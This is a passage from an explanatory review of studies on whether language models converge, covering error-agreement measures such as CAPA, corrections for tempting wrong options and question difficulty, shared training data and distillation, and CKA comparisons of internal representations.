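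Statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of size from the effect of training. If larger models always receive more training, the comparison includes no large models with little training or small models with a lot, so an analyst would have to guess how such models behave. Model families that train every size on the same data, such as Pythia, are more informative, but the comparison between vision and language used families from several developers.

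Developers also make similar choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many of them aim for systems that resemble human reasoning, and that some designs succeed because they suit the available hardware. If developers of the largest models use similar architectures and web data, their models could become alike for reasons that have little to do with capacity. The same increase in size might then produce less convergence among models with more varied designs.

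Some released models aren't independent of each other, because the vision models include both CLIP models and fine-tuned versions that start from the same weights. The number of comparisons can also make the evidence look more extensive than it is. The 204 pairs come from only 12 language models in three families, and each language model appears in 17 pairs. If one family has an unusual feature, it affects dozens of results.

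Finally, these comparisons include few small task-specific networks. Even the smallest language models are general-purpose models that learned from broad collections of text, so their similarity to large ones can't show whether a large model has found the same solution as a small network trained only on a narrow task.

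## Agreement in answers and errors across released models

Comparing the answers of released models tests whether they compute similar functions, at least on the questions asked. It doesn't require the models' weights, so it can include closed models such as GPT and Claude.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

More accurate models agree more often simply because they are right more often. If two models make errors independently, both are right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) when each is 90% accurate, but on only 25% when each is 50% accurate. Agreement on wrong answers is more informative, because a question usually has several wrong answers but only one right one.

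Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a score called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they answered independently and their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. With four options, two models that are 90% accurate should agree on 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 81.3% of questions. If they agree on 87%, their CAPA is about 0.30. Two models that are 50% accurate should agree on 0.25 + 0.25/3, or about 33.3%. If they agree on 60%, their CAPA is 0.40. The less accurate pair agrees on fewer questions, but its agreement exceeds the expected level by more.

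CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, so the score depends on confidence. Suppose two identical models always give the right one of two options a probability of 0.7. Their observed agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the same as the expected agreement, so their CAPA is 0. If they were fully confident every time, and right on the same 70% of questions, their CAPA would be 1. Stronger models could therefore score higher partly because they are more confident, although Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures.

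### How often models share wrong answers

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, using two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA scores against the other models in its group that came from different developers. The errors of more accurate models were more alike on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

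Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure that ignores confidence. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They studied models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard and from HELM, Stanford's leaderboard, and fitted a regression to find which characteristics of a pair predict shared errors. The last three rows of the table are calculated from that regression, for models from different developers whose accuracy is one standard deviation above or below average.

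| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option, if models chose at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Two accurate models | 45% | 74% |
| Two inaccurate models | 39% | 52% |
| One accurate and one inaccurate model | 38% | 58% |

In both sets, accurate models share wrong answers with each other more often than with inaccurate models. The effect is much larger on HELM. The two studies overlap in their models and questions, so their evidence isn't fully independent.

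On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by 2.2 points.

Once the regression included accuracy, making both Hugging Face models larger by one standard deviation raised agreement by only about 0.3 points. Widening the gap between their sizes by one standard deviation had a larger effect, lowering agreement by about 2.2 points. But larger models are usually more accurate, and holding accuracy fixed removes any effect that size has through accuracy. The regression therefore suggests that if size makes errors more alike, it does so mainly by making models more accurate, which would fit the capacity hypothesis.

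### Newer models

Two small comparisons from 2026 also suggest that stronger models agree more. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.041 for pairs of small models and 0.164 for pairs of frontier models, with mixed pairs in between. But most of its frontier models are also newer and closed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, which suggests that the stronger models agreed more partly because they were better at the task.

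*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used language models to score texts on qualities such as sentiment and management clarity. When the models had to count specific items in a text, the correlation between an OpenAI model and a Google model rose from 0.43 for older versions to 0.75 for frontier ones. The newer models also followed the counting rule more accurately. But the models still disagreed substantially on every quality except sentiment.

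*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides a possible counterexample. The two best models across 62 tasks, Claude and Gemini, had nearly unrelated errors, with a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models' errors had an average correlation of 0.90. This is only one pair of strong models, but it shows that good performance doesn't guarantee similar errors.

### Tempting answers and hard questions

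Independent models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 80% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two independent models that are both wrong then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, twice the random rate. The average agreement of 60% on HELM could therefore arise without any special similarity between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models choose the same wrong option 87% of the time when they miss a question, which could have the same explanation.

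Tempting wrong options could also make agreement on errors rise with accuracy. Suppose a test has 20 trick questions, on which every model picks the same wrong option, and 30 plain questions with three wrong options each. Weak models miss all 50 and choose randomly among the wrong options on the plain ones, so on average they agree on (20 + 10)/50 = 60% of their errors. Stronger models answer the plain questions correctly and miss only the trick questions, so they agree on 100% of their errors, even though their answers to the trick questions are the same as the weak models'.

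Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often models make the same errors after accounting for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each wrong answer attracts models. Models still shared more errors than expected, with an average corrected score of about 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose free-text answers were most alike in meaning had nearly the same score as pairs whose answers were least alike.

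Their correction still does not account for the difficulty of the questions. If two models miss the same hard half of a test, both are wrong on every question that either one misses. Under the correction, the expected overlap is only a third of those questions, because the calculation treats the models' failures as independent.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, add question difficulty to the baseline. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. They treat every answer option as a separate item, which also accounts for tempting wrong options. In data from the same two leaderboards, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

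This correction may also remove real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model lacks the same piece of knowledge, the questions that require it simply look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, even though these models probably share data and design. The excess reappeared as they added models from other developers. If all strong models had converged, the corrected measure might miss it, because there would be no different model to compare them with.

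Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They conclude that some excess agreement on Hugging Face is real, but that the HELM data are inconclusive. They study the amount of excess agreement, so they don't establish whether it still rises with accuracy after the correction. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains their trend.

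The order of the answer options can also affect patterns in models' errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines the errors of 24 models for patterns beyond differences in overall skill. The largest was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options, but this pattern depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After a stricter scoring rule removed the effect of letter preferences on guesses, only a marginal excess remained, which Ali links to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

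### Faulty answer keys

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a question, models that answer it correctly appear to share an error. Two perfect models would score 95% on a test whose key is wrong on 5% of questions, and they would agree on every question they were marked wrong on. The problem grows as models improve, because mistakes in the key account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

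*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in Fermi estimation, which asks for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. The errors of different models still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after adjustment for extreme values and the size of the true answer. Small general-purpose models can therefore share many errors too. The audit is weaker evidence about strong models, which make fewer genuine mistakes.

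### Shared data and distillation

Most large language models train on overlapping collections of web text, so they may learn the same false claims. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this overlap, along with similar post-training and architectures, helps explain why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini make similar forecasting errors. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

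Those correlations are less striking than they look, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half the outcomes are "yes" and two models' forecasts each have a standard deviation of 0.25, but are unrelated to each other or to the outcomes. The correlation between their errors would still be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.0625 is the variance of each model's forecasts. Kim and colleagues' comparison of résumé ratings has a similar weakness, because it subtracts the same human rating from every model's rating.

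Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can pass on mistakes more directly. Partly to limit this problem, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. But developers can train on text generated by another company's model, and they don't always disclose how their models are related. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions both models missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

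In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models. Origins such as family or contributor matched the clusters better than overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects, neither of which matched closely. In the Fermi experiment, though, models from the same family didn't make detectably more similar errors than other models.

In the repeated training runs described earlier, copies of a model trained from different seeds disagree less at larger sizes, even though the copies at every size share their training data. This is the strongest evidence that data overlap doesn't fully explain the agreement between models.

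### Similar representations but different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared internal representations and answers in the same models. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They also tested two models with 70 and 72 billion weights.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at an estimated decision point, the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently.

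The fall in CKA is weaker evidence of different reasoning than it seems, because CKA can also fall when a network's activations are stretched in ways that don't change its outputs. These models also have different vocabularies, so their last layers have to predict different sets of tokens.

CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906), which is more direct evidence that models can have similar representations but answer differently. CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows fewer correct methods, so models that succeed have to work more similarly. The overall pattern also appeared when they included the two largest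 models, but two models are too few to measure the effect of size.

### Untrained models

Surprisingly, untrained models had a higher average CKA than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture and that training makes models less similar.

The reported CKA scores are not corrected for width or sample size, so it is uncertain whether this result would hold after correction. Models of this size typically have a few thousand units per layer. With 3,000 independent units and 800 problems, the chance level from the previous section is 3,000/3,800, or about 0.79, so most of the untrained models' score could be due to chance.

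Trained models of the same width can have a much lower effective dimension. If that dimension were 100, their chance level would be 100/900, or about 0.11. Using these chance levels as the thresholds in the calibration formula gives about 0.35 for the untrained models and 0.56 for the trained ones, which reverses their order. These dimensions are only illustrative, and if the untrained models also had a low effective dimension, they could still score higher after calibration.

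The overlap between nearest neighbours is better evidence for the result, because the overlap expected by chance doesn't rise with width. Untrained models shared 59.2% of their neighbours and trained models shared 43.5%. With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance overlap would be only about 0.6%. The untrained models' greater similarity is therefore probably not just an effect of width.

But untrained models may agree because of surface features of the problems. The problems come from four benchmarks with different formats and lengths, and even a random network's representation depends on the words it receives. Two untrained networks could therefore both place similarly worded problems close together. Training may replace these surface similarities with more useful ones that vary between models. Even then, larger trained models could be more alike than smaller trained ones, but comparing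 trained with untrained models doesn't test this.
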